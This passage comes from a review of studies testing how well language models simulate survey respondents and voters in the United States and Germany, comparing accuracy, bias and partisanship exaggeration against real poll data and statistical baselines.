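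*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) did include benchmarks of this kind, with newer models and other questions. It compared each model with a lookup table of the usual answer among people with the same demographic profile. On American attitudes, the best models only matched the table. On World Values Survey questions from 63 countries, every model did 11 to 22 points worse than the table. Lower predictability outside the United States therefore seems unlikely to fully explain the models' worse performance there. But only the American personas stated party and political views, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

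The vote results may also help explain why Americans looked so easy to simulate in other studies. Argyle and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.73 for the 2016 vote, more than twice the best value here. Qu and Wang attribute the shortfall to the few political items they could use. Their personas included a position on a left-right scale but no party identification. The models and vote questions also differ, but the gap is consistent with the suspicion that much of the American advantage depends on giving the model each persona's party. The interview year seems to matter less, since Qu and Wang found much the same accuracy when they repeated their simulation with Americans interviewed in 2017.

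### Two answer options and four

Qu and Wang also ran the American vote question with four options, and accuracy fell sharply. The options were Democrat, Republican, another party, and a combined category for people who gave no answer, didn't know or would not vote.

| Options | Kappa | Cramér's V | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.306 | 0.324 | 65.9% |
| Four | 0.109 | 0.157 | 29.2% |

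The published figures imply chance agreement of about 0.51 with two options and 0.21 with four. If kappa had stayed at 0.306, the agreement score with four options would have been 0.21 + 0.306 × 0.79, or about 45%. So about 21 points of the 37-point drop come from lower chance agreement, and about 16 come from a poorer match between the model and the people.

If the same thing happens when the additional options are real parties, a model will score lower in multiparty countries such as Germany or Sweden than in the United States, even with equally good knowledge of all three. Correcting for chance will remove only part of the gap. Kappa is also not fully comparable between the two tests. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that it depends on the number of categories and on how common each one is.

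The test doesn't represent a multiparty election well, though. The two additional options are a residual category for small parties and a mixture of non-voters, undecided people and people who refused to answer. Predicting who won't vote is a different task from distinguishing a Social Democrat from a Green, and the persona contained little that would help with it. The two-option version also dropped all respondents outside the two main parties. They were probably the hardest to predict, so some of the gain may come from leaving them out.

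With four options, chance agreement is at least 0.25 when the simulated and real shares are the same. Here it was 0.21, so the model's overall shares must have been badly wrong, with too many people in categories that few real respondents chose. The model may have wrongly estimated how many Americans vote for small parties or don't vote at all. If so, the result would have little to do with the difficulty of choosing among several serious parties.

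A better test would vary only the number of parties within one country, for example by simulating German voters once with all the parties and once with the parties merged into a left and a right bloc. If kappa with two blocs rose to the American level, the number of options would explain most of the German disadvantage. If it stayed well below that level, the cause would have to be the model's knowledge of Germany or how well the persona predicts German votes. Qu and Wang could not do this with American data, and their result shows only that adding options can lower accuracy within a single country.

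### A liberal shift on votes but not on the environment

The last American test measured political slant. Qu and Wang counted a Democratic vote and a preference for the environment as the liberal choices, and compared how often simulated and real respondents made them. The simulated liberal share was 16.33 percentage points too high for votes and 6.10 points too low for the environment.

The first figure fits other findings of a left-leaning tendency in ChatGPT, but the second does not, and a single correction for liberal bias would make the environmental results worse. *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (2025) similarly found that models showed a strong bias and too little variation on each topic, and that the bias varied randomly from one topic to the next.

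Even on one topic, the direction of the shift may depend on the persona. When the personas lacked the environmental items, GPT-3.5 apparently gave the same answer for every simulated American, and the other published figures suggest that this answer was to protect the environment. The liberal share would then have been about 62 points too high. The small conservative shift appeared when the items were included, perhaps because the model treated a lack of donations, memberships and demonstrations as a sign that a person would choose growth.

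A bias that varies this much also limits what one question can show about countries. The model's default answer may be close to American and Swedish views on the environment but closer to Brazilian or Japanese views on another subject. The results of Jiang and colleagues' comparison of Americans and Chinese varied by topic in this way. In Wang's European data, too, the match between simulated and real individuals differed more between questions than between countries. The average correlation for a country was no higher than 0.08, while correlations for individual questions ranged from about −0.15 for feelings about household income to 0.14 for happiness and life satisfaction.

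## Simulations of American elections

Language models should simulate American presidential elections more accurately than almost any others, because two candidates take nearly all the votes, English-language text about these elections is abundant, and the American National Election Studies (ANES) supplies detailed personas. This accuracy would support the idea that models simulate English-speaking countries best if it comes from their knowledge of American voters, but not if it comes mainly from a persona prompt that nearly states how the person voted.

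### The argument for algorithmic fidelity

Argyle and colleagues started from a common complaint, that language models reproduce the prejudices in their training text. They argued that GPT-3 had many biases, each typical of a different part of the population, and that a persona prompt could select the right one. They called this property "algorithmic fidelity", meaning the degree to which a model reproduces the connections between ideas, attitudes and social background found in real groups. They proposed four criteria for it:

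- People cannot tell simulated answers from real ones.
- People can infer the persona from the answers.
- The answers follow naturally from the persona.
- Relationships in the simulated data, such as the one between churchgoing and voting, match those in real data.

They set no numerical threshold for any of these.

To test the first two criteria, the researchers had GPT-3 write lists of four words describing Democrats and Republicans, and mixed these with lists by real Americans. The 2,873 people who judged the lists thought a human had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. The judges also guessed whether the writer was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent, and were right for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, compared with 33% for random guessing.

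The vote test used ANES respondents from three elections. Each persona had ten items, including party identification and ideology, except in 2020, when state and feelings about the flag were not available.

| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican share, simulated | 39.1% | 43.2% | 47.2% |
| Republican share, ANES respondents | 40.4% | 47.7% | 41.2% |
| Agreement score, everyone | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
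| Cohen's kappa, everyone | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Agreement score, strong partisans | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Agreement score, weak partisans | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Agreement score, independents | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Cohen's kappa, independents | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

The 2020 results are the best evidence for the method. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so the model could not have recalled the outcome, yet it predicted individual votes more accurately than for either of the other two years. Its aggregate estimate was the least accurate of the three, with Donald Trump's share six points too high.

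The simulated share for 2020 is very close to Trump's real share of the two-party vote, about 47.7%, but only by coincidence. The model was simulating that year's ANES respondents, and a correct simulation would have reproduced their share of 41.2%. Those respondents were unusually Democratic, which is why *PoSSUM* (2025), a method for surveying social-media users with language models, uses a different survey.

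In a third study, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 eleven of each respondent's answers from 2016 and had it supply the twelfth. They then used Cramér's V to measure how strongly each pair of items was related. The mean difference between the simulated and real values was only −0.026. They concluded that researchers of American politics could confidently use simulated samples to explore hypotheses before paying for interviews. The word-list study cost $29 in GPT-3 fees.

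This third result is weaker than it looks. Cramér's V has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a simulated relationship runs in the wrong direction. If older people like a group more in the real data and less in the simulated data, V can be identical in both. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel, leaving an average difference close to zero.

### How much of the accuracy comes from party identification

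GPT-3 matched 97% of strong partisans but was barely better than chance for independents in 2020. Argyle and colleagues point out that independents are hard for anyone to predict, since they tend to be less interested in politics and more torn between the two parties. But strong partisans are also easy for anyone to predict, because a persona prompt that describes a conservative and strong Republican already indicates how that person will probably vote.

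In *Are Large Language Models (LLMs) Good Social Predictors?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated the vote test with GPT-3.5, first with all ten persona items and then without party identification and ideology. They also trained a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees, on 80% of the respondents and tested it on other respondents.

| Persona | GPT-3.5 | Random forest |
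|---|---|---|
| All ten items | 90.8% | 90.3% |
| Without party and ideology | 61.6% | 69.2% |

With the full persona, GPT-3.5 and the random forest were nearly tied. Without the two political items, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points. The sample was split 51.9% to 48.1%, so always naming the more popular candidate would have scored almost 52%. Without the political items, GPT-3.5 beat that baseline by ten points, and the random forest beat it by seventeen.

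The comparison somewhat favors the random forest, which learned from the votes of similar respondents, while GPT-3.5 saw none. GPT-3.5's 61.6% agreement may be better than nothing for a researcher with no survey data, but chance agreement is about 50%, so the kappa is only about 0.23. This is close to the 0.145 that Qu and Wang found for American votes when the persona gave only demographic facts. The very high American scores reported by Qi, Lyu and Luo came from personas that stated the person's party.

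The random forest shows that the eight remaining items do contain information, but the model used it poorly. Yang and colleagues found a more extreme case with 4,941 Americans from the Gallup World Poll, an international survey. They gave six models each person's age, sex, marital status, education, employment, income and type of neighbourhood, and asked them to predict nine attitudes and behaviours. They measured the chance that a model ranks a random person who would say yes above a random person who would say no, which is 50% for guessing. All six models, including GPT-4, scored exactly 50.00 on seven of the nine questions, the same score a model gets by giving everyone the same answer. On one of the seven, whether the person had internet access, the random forest scored 95.

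Party identification and ideology, which overlap heavily, therefore account for most of the accuracy in this test. Argyle and colleagues' own experiments with shorter personas provide limited support for this conclusion, and including some of the other items, such as state of residence or interest in politics, slightly reduced accuracy.

### Averages, spread and relationships between answers

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, tested whether ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo could simulate a person's other opinions well when told that person's politics. The personas, based on 7,530 ANES respondents from 2016 and 2020, included party, ideology, voter registration and interest in the news as well as demographic facts. The model rated social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), about 30 times for each persona.

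For all eleven groups that ANES also covers, the simulated average rating was within one standard deviation of the real one, though that is a generous margin on this scale. The order of the groups was also largely right. The averages for subgroups of respondents were less accurate. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, and simulated Republicans' ratings were similarly exaggerated. Many of these errors were between 10 and 20 points.

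The simulated ratings also showed variance compression, especially for racial and religious groups. This matters to anyone who wants to use simulated respondents to plan a real survey, as Argyle and colleagues suggest. Bisbee and colleagues worked through an example. Suppose a researcher wants to show that partisans' preference for their own party over the other one has grown since 2012, when the average gap was 47.4 points. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a change at the 5% significance level, the number of respondents needed is roughly

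n ≈ 7.85 × (standard deviation / change)²

Bisbee and colleagues calculated how many people a study would need to detect the change, with a correction for small samples. They arrived at 129 people using the real data, where the change is 7.8 points and the standard deviation is 31.4. Using the simulated data, where the change is 12.5 points and the standard deviation is 16.1, they arrived at 16. A researcher who trusted the simulation and recruited 16 people would have only about a 15% chance of detecting the real change.

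The most damaging result concerns the relationships between answers and personal traits. Bisbee and colleagues ran 22 regressions, one for each group and year, to estimate how much each trait is associated with warmer or colder feelings when the other traits are held constant. The coefficients from the simulated data differed significantly from those from ANES in 48% of cases, and in 32% of those cases the sign was reversed. So about 15% of all coefficients would have led a researcher to the opposite conclusion. The simulated data were most accurate for ideology. The effect of party was in the right direction but usually too strong, and the results for traits such as age, race and income were much less accurate.

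This seems to contradict Argyle and colleagues' third study partly because the two measured different things. The third study used Cramér's V, which measures only the strength of the association between two variables. Regression coefficients also have a sign and separate the effect of one trait from the effects of the others. A model can therefore reproduce the strength of most pairwise associations and still get many coefficients wrong. The two studies also used different models and questions.

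Bisbee and colleagues also varied the persona. Leaving out all the demographic facts made almost no difference to the average error, but leaving out the political facts made it much larger for ratings of the parties, liberals, conservatives, gays and lesbians, and Muslims. Prompts beginning "I am" exaggerated polarisation less than prompts beginning "You are", but their overall error was larger.

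The same prompt gave different answers at different times. The results were nearly the same in April and June 2023, but OpenAI then updated the model, and by July the coldest ratings had become much warmer. On the fitted line, a rating of 0 in April corresponded to about 19 in July, and a rating of 100 to about 94. OpenAI kept the older version available only until September, after which nobody could repeat the original analysis.

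Bisbee and colleagues consider these results a best case because the questions come from a famous American survey and the model's training data covered both years. The model often did worse in their additional tests with other questions and countries.

### Simulated results for 2016, 2020 and 2024

When a persona contains no party or ideology, the simulated election result can be badly wrong in either direction. In *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2024) tried three kinds of prompt with GPT-4o. The first gave only demographic facts. The second added the candidates' biographies and the parties' policies. The third, called multi-step reasoning, first had the model place the person on a scale from very liberal to very conservative, then used that position in a second prompt about the vote. For comparison, they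 also ran this second prompt with the ideology respondents stated themselves. The table gives the Republican share of the two-party vote among ANES respondents.

| Prompt | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 63.3% | 30.1% |
| Plus candidates and policies | 66.4% | 10.0% |
| Plus the respondent's stated ideology | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| Plus an ideology inferred by the model | 48.3% | not tested |
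| Real respondents | 47.7% | 41.2% |

Given only demographic facts, GPT-4o overestimated the Republican share by almost 16 points in 2016 and underestimated it by 11 in 2020. Adding information about the candidates increased both errors. When the model was given respondents' ideology, its 2016 estimate came within a point of the actual share, but it overestimated the 2020 Republican share by 5.6 points. It gave the same share in both years, although the two groups of respondents had voted quite differently.

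Yu and colleagues describe a persistent left-leaning skew in the simpler prompts. This skew appears in their second test, which simulated the 2020 election in 21 states with artificial personas built from census and commercial data, but their 2016 figures show the opposite. In the 2020 test, the average error was 22.8 points with the first prompt, 15.0 with the second and 5.2 with the third. With the first two prompts, the average error equalled the average bias towards the Democrats, so the model erred in their favour in every state. With the third prompt, the average bias was only 0.3 points towards the Republicans, because errors in opposite directions mostly cancelled out.

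An average error of 5.2 points is a big improvement but still too large for forecasting close states such as Georgia, Arizona and Wisconsin, each of which Joe Biden won by less than one point. Copying every state's 2016 result would probably have given a smaller error. Yu and colleagues also developed their prompts step by step on elections whose results they already knew, so part of the improvement may not carry over to a new election.

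The simpler prompts were still inaccurate, even though GPT-4o's training data included both elections. A model that answers for one persona at a time apparently doesn't adjust its answers so that their total matches a result it has seen. It may do so when the prompt refers to the state's past votes, as Jiang and colleagues' second prompt did.

Since ideology helps so much, richer personas might help further. But real data on people's beliefs and habits are scarce, so developers often have a language model write the personas. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested such personas in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, using about a million of them and six open models. The first version gave each persona an age, sex, race and state drawn from census data. In the next, a model added facts such as income and occupation. A third also included opinions and tastes, including a political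 affiliation, and in the last the model wrote a free-form description of the person.

The more of each persona the model wrote, the further left the simulated electorate moved. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and voted as them, personas based only on census data came closest to the real 2024 result. Those the model described freely produced a Democratic victory in every state, although Trump had won 31 of the 50. The shift was similar for 2016 and 2020, and it also appeared when one model wrote the personas and another answered for them. On questions outside politics, personas with more model-written text more often preferred an expensive environmentally friendly car to a cheaper one, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*.

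Political information therefore makes simulations more accurate when it comes from the real person, but can make them less accurate when a model invents it. In Yu and colleagues' test, an ideology inferred by the model worked well for the 2016 total, but the model only had to choose one position from a short list and was given the parties' policies. Li and colleagues' models could add any details that made a character plausible and sympathetic, and their descriptions became more positive in tone as they grew longer.

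### Exaggerated differences between the parties

Bisbee and colleagues' finding that simulated partisans are too partisan has held up with newer models. Part of the reason may be that models have an exaggerated picture of the parties to begin with. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, had models place each party on ANES issue scales, such as one from 1 for government health insurance to 7 for private insurance. They compared these placements with where Democrats and Republicans place themselves. They describe the exaggeration with a formula from research on human stereotypes:

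predicted Republican average = (1 + γ) × real Republican average − γ × real Democratic average

The prediction is correct if γ is 0 and moves away from the other party if γ is positive. For example, if Republicans actually average 5 and Democrats 3, a γ of 0.5 gives a predicted Republican average of 1.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 3 = 6 and a predicted Democratic average of 2, so the difference grows from two points to four. People also exaggerate this way, but the models did so more than the survey respondents who had answered the same questions. Explaining the error to the model beforehand, or asking it to revise its answer, reduced the exaggeration but did not remove it.

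The most recent evidence is from *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026), which simulated three American surveys with personas that specified age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The table shows the results for one survey, in which 622 online workers answered 14 questions on climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. Each figure is the simulated value divided by the real one, so 1 is correct.

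| | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between opinions on unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread of answers within each party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variation explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

Across all the surveys, party explained between 2.5 and 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in real ones. Political scientists have known since the 1960s that most people form opinions issue by issue, and that only the politically engaged hold consistently liberal or conservative views. Almost all the simulated respondents, however, have the consistent views of the politically engaged.

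GPT-6.1-Sol, an OpenAI model that Bang and colleagues tested in October 2026, is the most extreme on every measure. However, it answered all the questions for a persona at once, while the two open models answered them separately, and access to its earlier answers may have made it more consistent. The result does at least show that a more capable model is not necessarily more realistic.

This also explains how a model can predict votes well and opinions badly. Suppose a model predicts that every Republican takes the party's side. If 90% of Republicans vote for their party's candidate but only 60% share the party's position on some issue, the model predicts 90% of their votes correctly but 60% of their opinions on that issue. A model that relies heavily on party therefore loses little accuracy in American presidential elections.

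The usual remedies for the excessive correlations are to make the model's output more random, to tell it that real people hold mixed views, or to add a life story. Bang and colleagues found that these weaken the correlations, but mostly by making each simulated person answer at random. Real people tend to give the same answer when asked again ten days later, but Qwen's personas were only 33% to 59% as consistent when treated in these ways.

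Their alternative, latent-predisposition personas, gives simulated respondents stable individual differences. The program randomly assigns each respondent a level of political engagement, priorities among six basic values, and departures from the party line on particular issues. Respondents with little interest in politics get many departures, and very engaged ones get none. The method then makes each persona's answers more consistent and adjusts the totals within each party to match a real survey. With Qwen, the correlation between unrelated issues fell from 1.73 to 1.10 times the real value. At the same level of consistency, the method had a smaller error in the correlations than any alternative, in all six combinations of two open models and three surveys.

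Errors were still larger than the differences between two samples of real people, and the gains with GPT-6.1-Sol were only partial. The larger drawback is that the method needs real poll results for each question, broken down by party, so it can make a simulated public more lifelike but cannot replace polling.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared real and simulated respondents on their whole sets of answers to 100 questions from the 2024 ANES. The persona attributes included party and ideology. For each real person, they found the simulated respondent with the most similar answers and measured the distance between the two. They then divided the distance for the worst-covered people, those whose closest match was furthest away, by the same distance among real people. A score of 1 means that the simulated sample is as good as another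 real one.

Six language models scored between 1.28 and 1.37, where lower is better. All six did worse than a program that drew each answer independently from the real totals, which scored 1.25. A statistical model that also preserved the correlations between pairs of questions scored 1.09. Both programs had access to the real answers of the people being simulated, so they are reference points that a pollster could not use in place of a language model. Larger models, more reasoning or a full record of the person's earlier answers sometimes closed the gap with the independent draws, but no setting reached 1.09.

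### New questions and familiar ones

Verasight, an American polling company, has run several tests of simulations on questions from its own surveys. It sells surveys of people, so it has a commercial interest in showing that simulations fail, but it has published its prompts and question wordings and also reports the successes.

In the first test, Morris (2025), in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, simulated 1,500 respondents from June 2025, with party and ideology in the personas. The best of several OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini, put approval of Trump at 39% when the real figure was 42%, and disapproval at 60% when it was 55%. Individual answers were less accurate. About 20% of the people who disapproved of Trump became approvers in the simulation. Morris also asked about a newer proposal to limit local zoning rules so that developers could build more homes:

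| | Real respondents | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Limit local zoning rules | 28% | 59% |
| Keep them unchanged | 43% | 41% |
| Don't know | 29% | 0% |

The simulation reversed the result, and no simulated respondent was undecided. Party affiliation does little to predict opinion on such a question, and most of the error seems to come from assigning opinions to people who had none.

A better model and more information did not reliably make the simulations more accurate. Morris, Leff and Enns (2025), in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, switched to GPT-5, told it to reason step by step, and added each person's turnout record and opinion of Trump's tariffs. The version that was most accurate on voting intentions for Congress came within one point, but it was the least accurate of the four on approval of Trump. On whether to deport most undocumented immigrants,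 the version with the most information was 11.3 points off.

The most elaborate attempt is in Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*. They drew 1,000 personas from census data and used some 15,000 real interviews to estimate each one's party, ideology, 2024 vote, finances and news sources. GPT-5.4 then gave a probability for every answer option. The average error over 16 questions was 6.6 points, but it varied a great deal:

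| Question | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| Vote for Congress in 2026 | 1.8 |
| Approval of Trump | 2.1 |
| Pardons for the January 6 attack | 5.4 |
| Government health insurance for all | 6.5 |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 9.2 |
| Considering a new party's candidate for Congress | 10.1 |
| Taxes, spending and the deficit | 11.0 |
| Having heard of the January 2026 strike on Venezuela | 12.8 |

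The first two errors are about as large as the difference one would expect between two real polls of 1,000 people. Pollsters ask those two questions all the time, and party and past vote almost completely predict the answers. The 10.1-point error on a new party suggests that even for Americans, accuracy depends on the choice being the usual one between Democrats and Republicans. Raising the number of personas from 500 to 5,000 reduced the overall error by only 0.1 points, so sample size does not explain the error.

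The simulated partisans in Morris and colleagues' study were too moderate, whereas simulations with personas based on real people usually exaggerate partisanship. The errors were largest within the parties, at 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans. The study's procedure may explain the difference. Morris and colleagues estimated each persona's party, ideology and past vote with separate statistical models, which probably produced more liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats than exist. They also told GPT-5.4 to consider whether a person's past vote "complicates" the party signal, and to give probabilities instead of a single answer.

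## Simulations of German voters

In the United States, GPT-3.5 predicted votes as well as a random forest once the persona prompt stated party and ideology, because those two facts almost determine how an American votes. They are less predictive in Germany. *Vox Populi, Vox AI?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz, 2024) found that a version of GPT-3.5 given equally detailed personas of Germans matched only 46% of their reported votes. The shortfall is partly due to the model and partly due to German votes being harder for any method to predict.

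### GPT-3.5 and the 2017 federal election

The real answers come from 1,905 eligible voters whom GLES interviewed in person after the 2017 election. Each persona included a voter's age, gender, education, income, employment, religiosity and residence in East or West Germany. It also included their left-right position, the party they leaned towards and how strongly, and their views on immigration and income inequality. The prompt, written in German and in the first person, included a question about whether the person had voted and for which party list. GPT-3.5 answered by completing a sentence that began "I have". Von der Heyde and colleagues collected five answers per persona and averaged them.

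They scored each party by F1, which combines two quantities. The hit rate (or recall) is the share of a party's real voters whom the model assigned to that party. Precision is the share of the people assigned to the party who really voted for it. F1 always lies between the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate / (precision + hit rate)

For comparison, they fitted a conventional regression to the same survey, using the same facts about each person. The last column below is calculated from their cross-tabulation of party identification and vote.

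| | Share in survey | GPT-3.5's share | F1, GPT-3.5 | F1, regression | Voters who lean towards the party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 26.9% | about right | 0.62 | 0.73 | 76% |
| SPD | 18.0% | about right | 0.52 | 0.67 | 71% |
| Greens | 11.7% | too high | 0.52 | 0.70 | 65% |
| Left | 9.9% | too high | 0.45 | 0.64 | 59% |
| FDP | 10.3% | too low | 0.34 | 0.50 | 38% |
| AfD | 8.5% | too low | 0.33 | 0.58 | 41% |
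| Small parties | 3.6% | too low | 0.11 | 0.31 | 20% |
| Non-voters | 10.6% | too high (16.5%) | 0.25 | 0.35 | – |

GPT-3.5's training data covered the 2017 election, but memorized results don't seem to have shaped these totals. The Greens actually won 8.9% of the list votes and the AfD 12.6%. The survey had too many Green voters and too few AfD voters, and the model's totals were even further off in the same directions.

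With so many options, chance agreement is only about 0.16, so a match rate of 46% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.36, half of the 0.73 that Argyle and colleagues reported for Americans in 2016. The regression matched 62% of the German votes, for a kappa of about 0.55. On these figures, about half of the gap between the two countries would remain even with a good statistical model, because the persona details predict a German's vote less well than an American's.

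This split is rough. Von der Heyde and colleagues describe no separate test sample, so the regression was probably fitted to the same votes it was predicting, which would inflate its accuracy. They also ran GPT-3.5 at a setting that makes its answers vary, to imitate the unpredictability of real people. This predicts individual votes somewhat less accurately than always taking the most likely answer, as Argyle and colleagues did. Finally, they included non-voters, whom Argyle and colleagues left out.

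### Party supporters and everyone else

Von der Heyde and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 captures typical party supporters but misses voters whose choice has several causes. The last column of the table supports the claim about missed voters. The F1 scores fall almost exactly in line with the share of a party's voters who lean towards it. Most CDU/CSU voters said they leaned towards the party, so the leaning given in the persona usually matched their vote. Only about four in ten FDP and AfD voters leaned towards the party they chose, and for the rest the model had to predict the vote from the remaining facts in the persona.

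GPT-3.5 used those facts crudely. Von der Heyde and colleagues ran one regression on the real votes and another on the simulated ones to compare how much each fact changed the probability of voting for each party, holding the other facts constant. Party identification had similar effects in both regressions for most parties, as did left-right position for the Left and the AfD, the parties at the two ends of the scale. Most other effects differed. Among real voters, wanting less immigration made a Green vote less likely and an AfD vote more likely, but GPT-3.5 reproduced only the first effect. Green and AfD supporters in the survey also disliked each other's party and clearly avoided voting for it, but the simulated votes showed no such pattern.

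In other cases GPT-3.5 relied on stereotypes. It was more likely to predict a vote for the Left or the AfD if the person lived in East Germany, and a vote for the Greens or the Left if the person was a woman. Neither attribute had a clear effect on real votes once the regression controlled for the person's other attributes. Income and education helped to distinguish real AfD voters from those of the Left, the Greens and the FDP, but GPT-3.5 made little use of them.

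GPT-3.5 falls furthest behind the regression on AfD voters, where its F1 score is 0.25 lower, compared with 0.16 lower for FDP voters. Both methods have difficulty recognising FDP voters. A method that uses voters' views on immigration can recognise AfD voters more accurately than GPT-3.5 did.

The claim about typical supporters is more doubtful. The paper doesn't report separate match rates for people with and without a party, but its figures set an upper limit. About three quarters of the respondents leaned towards a party. Even if all of GPT-3.5's correct answers had been about these people, it would have matched only about 60% of them, yet about 71% of them voted for the party they leaned towards. Simply predicting that they would all do so would therefore have matched about 55% of the whole sample, even counting everyone without a party as a miss. GPT-3.5's match rate was nine points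 lower, although it was given each person's party leaning and about eleven other facts.

GPT-3.5 had particular trouble with people who leaned towards no party. After up to three attempts, 78 respondents still had at least one simulated answer that named no party and did not say whether the person had voted. Two thirds of these 78 leaned towards no party, compared with 22% of the other respondents. Some of the surplus non-voters were people GPT-3.5 wrongly treated as ineligible because of their age. In 16 answers it wrote that a person aged between 58 and 94 was too old to vote, and in 51 it wrongly treated the person as too young. Removing everyone it had misclassified as ineligible barely changed the results.

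### Newer models on the same election

A more capable model does not necessarily correct the vote totals. *Learning from Convenience Samples* (Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and several small open models with the same 2017 survey and nearly the same persona items. The table gives one set of GPT-4o's simulated vote shares, in percent.

| | Survey | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
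| CDU/CSU | 25.5 | 18.1 |
| SPD | 17.1 | 18.7 |
| Greens | 11.4 | 8.9 |
| FDP | 10.1 | 3.3 |
| Left | 9.5 | 24.3 |
| AfD | 8.2 | 24.5 |
| Small parties | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Non-voters | 14.5 | 1.9 |

About a third of the simulated votes would have to change to reproduce the survey results. GPT-4o gave the AfD three times its real share and underestimated the Greens, whereas GPT-3.5 had underestimated the AfD and overestimated the Greens. Holtdirk and colleagues link the overestimates for the Left and the AfD to personas that leave out party identification. When a persona is well to the left or right of centre and names no party, the model seems to choose the party at that end of the scale.

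Individual-level accuracy has improved more clearly. Ahnert and colleagues reran von der Heyde and colleagues' prompt on Germans from 2017 and 2025. A larger model helped much more there than in the United States. Moving from Llama 8B to Qwen 32B, two open models, raised F1 by about 0.22 for both German elections and by 0.08 for the American one. Adding this to the gain from forcing the model to choose among the listed options gives a rough idea of the best and worst cases:

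| | United States, 2016 | Germany, 2017 | Germany, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, first-word probabilities | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Qwen 32B, forced choice | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Real answers shuffled at random | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The first two rows are sums of estimated effects, so they are approximate. This F1 weights every option equally, so random shuffling scores one divided by the number of options (three for Americans, nine or ten for Germans). With the better model and method, Germany scores only 0.07 below the United States and is further above chance.

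This result is not enough to conclude that models now simulate Germans better. One of the three American options was not voting, which the persona does little to predict, and a poor score on one option out of three lowers the average considerably. But the result does show how much of the American advantage can depend on the model, the method of reading its answers and the number of options. In the 2025 column, accuracy was as high as for 2017, even though developers released most of these models before the 2025 survey began and the rest shortly afterwards. This is good evidence that the models were not recalling the election outcome.

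### Germany's most important problem

*Algorithmic Fidelity of Large Language Models in Generating Synthetic German Public Opinions* (Ma, Yoztyurk and colleagues, 2024) examines a question that people answer in their own words: what is the most important problem facing Germany today? The real answers come from ten rounds of the GLES panel between November 2019 and late 2021. The researchers prompted three open models, Llama 2, Gemma and Mixtral, in German, using personas that stated age, gender, region, school and vocational qualifications, and the party the person supported. They sorted the answers into 16 topics with a classifier trained on 1,500 hand-coded examples.

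The main measure is the Jensen-Shannon distance between two distributions of topics, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no topic in common. In the first round, Llama 2 scored 0.28, Mixtral 0.29 and Gemma 0.62. The prompt gave the date as November 2019, but 42% of Gemma's answers were about COVID-19, which no survey respondent could have mentioned then. A model trained on later text can include later events when it simulates an earlier survey.

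Llama 2, the only model that Ma and colleagues ran on all ten rounds, followed the change in public concerns when the pandemic came but exaggerated it. For spring 2020, 92% of its answers were about health policy, and they were much less varied than the real ones. Ma and colleagues also report that the simulation gets worse as real answers become more diverse, but over time their figures show a slightly better match in the more diverse rounds. The correlation between diversity and the distance between simulated and real answers is −0.35, which could easily be chance with only ten rounds.

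Their comparison of party supporters is more reliable. A group whose members mostly name the same problem is easier to simulate than a divided one, so Ma and colleagues compared each group's distance with the variety of its real answers. Llama 2 matched Green and Left supporters better than expected from that variety. It matched AfD supporters worse than expected, and worse than any other group. This agrees with von der Heyde and colleagues' result for votes, although the models, years and question were different. Every persona in Ma and colleagues' study named a party, so the lack of a party label can't be the only reason GPT-3.5 did badly on AfD voters.

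Party was again the most useful item in the persona. Giving Llama 2 all six items reduced the distance by 0.15 compared with a prompt that described only a German citizen, and leaving out party undid more of this gain than leaving out any other item. But when the persona had only one item, the model exaggerated the association between that item and the problem named. For party, Cramér's V was 0.16 in the survey, 0.17 with the full persona, and 0.35 with party alone. For region, it was 0.06 in the survey and 0.42 with region alone.

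### Small changes to the prompt

Rewording a prompt without altering its meaning can also change how a simulated German electorate votes. *Human Preferences in Large Language Model Latent Space* (Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2025) studied this in 14 small open models with personas based on the 2021 GLES. The personas included demographic facts and left-right position but no party identification. The researchers paraphrased each prompt and measured how far each wording's distribution over parties was from the average across all wordings.

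The researchers used party statements from the Wahl-O-Mat, a German website that helps voters compare parties, to find components inside each model that are linked to a particular party. They then measured how strongly each persona activated these components, instead of using the models' written answers. The resulting "vote shares" describe associations within the model, and its written answers might differ.

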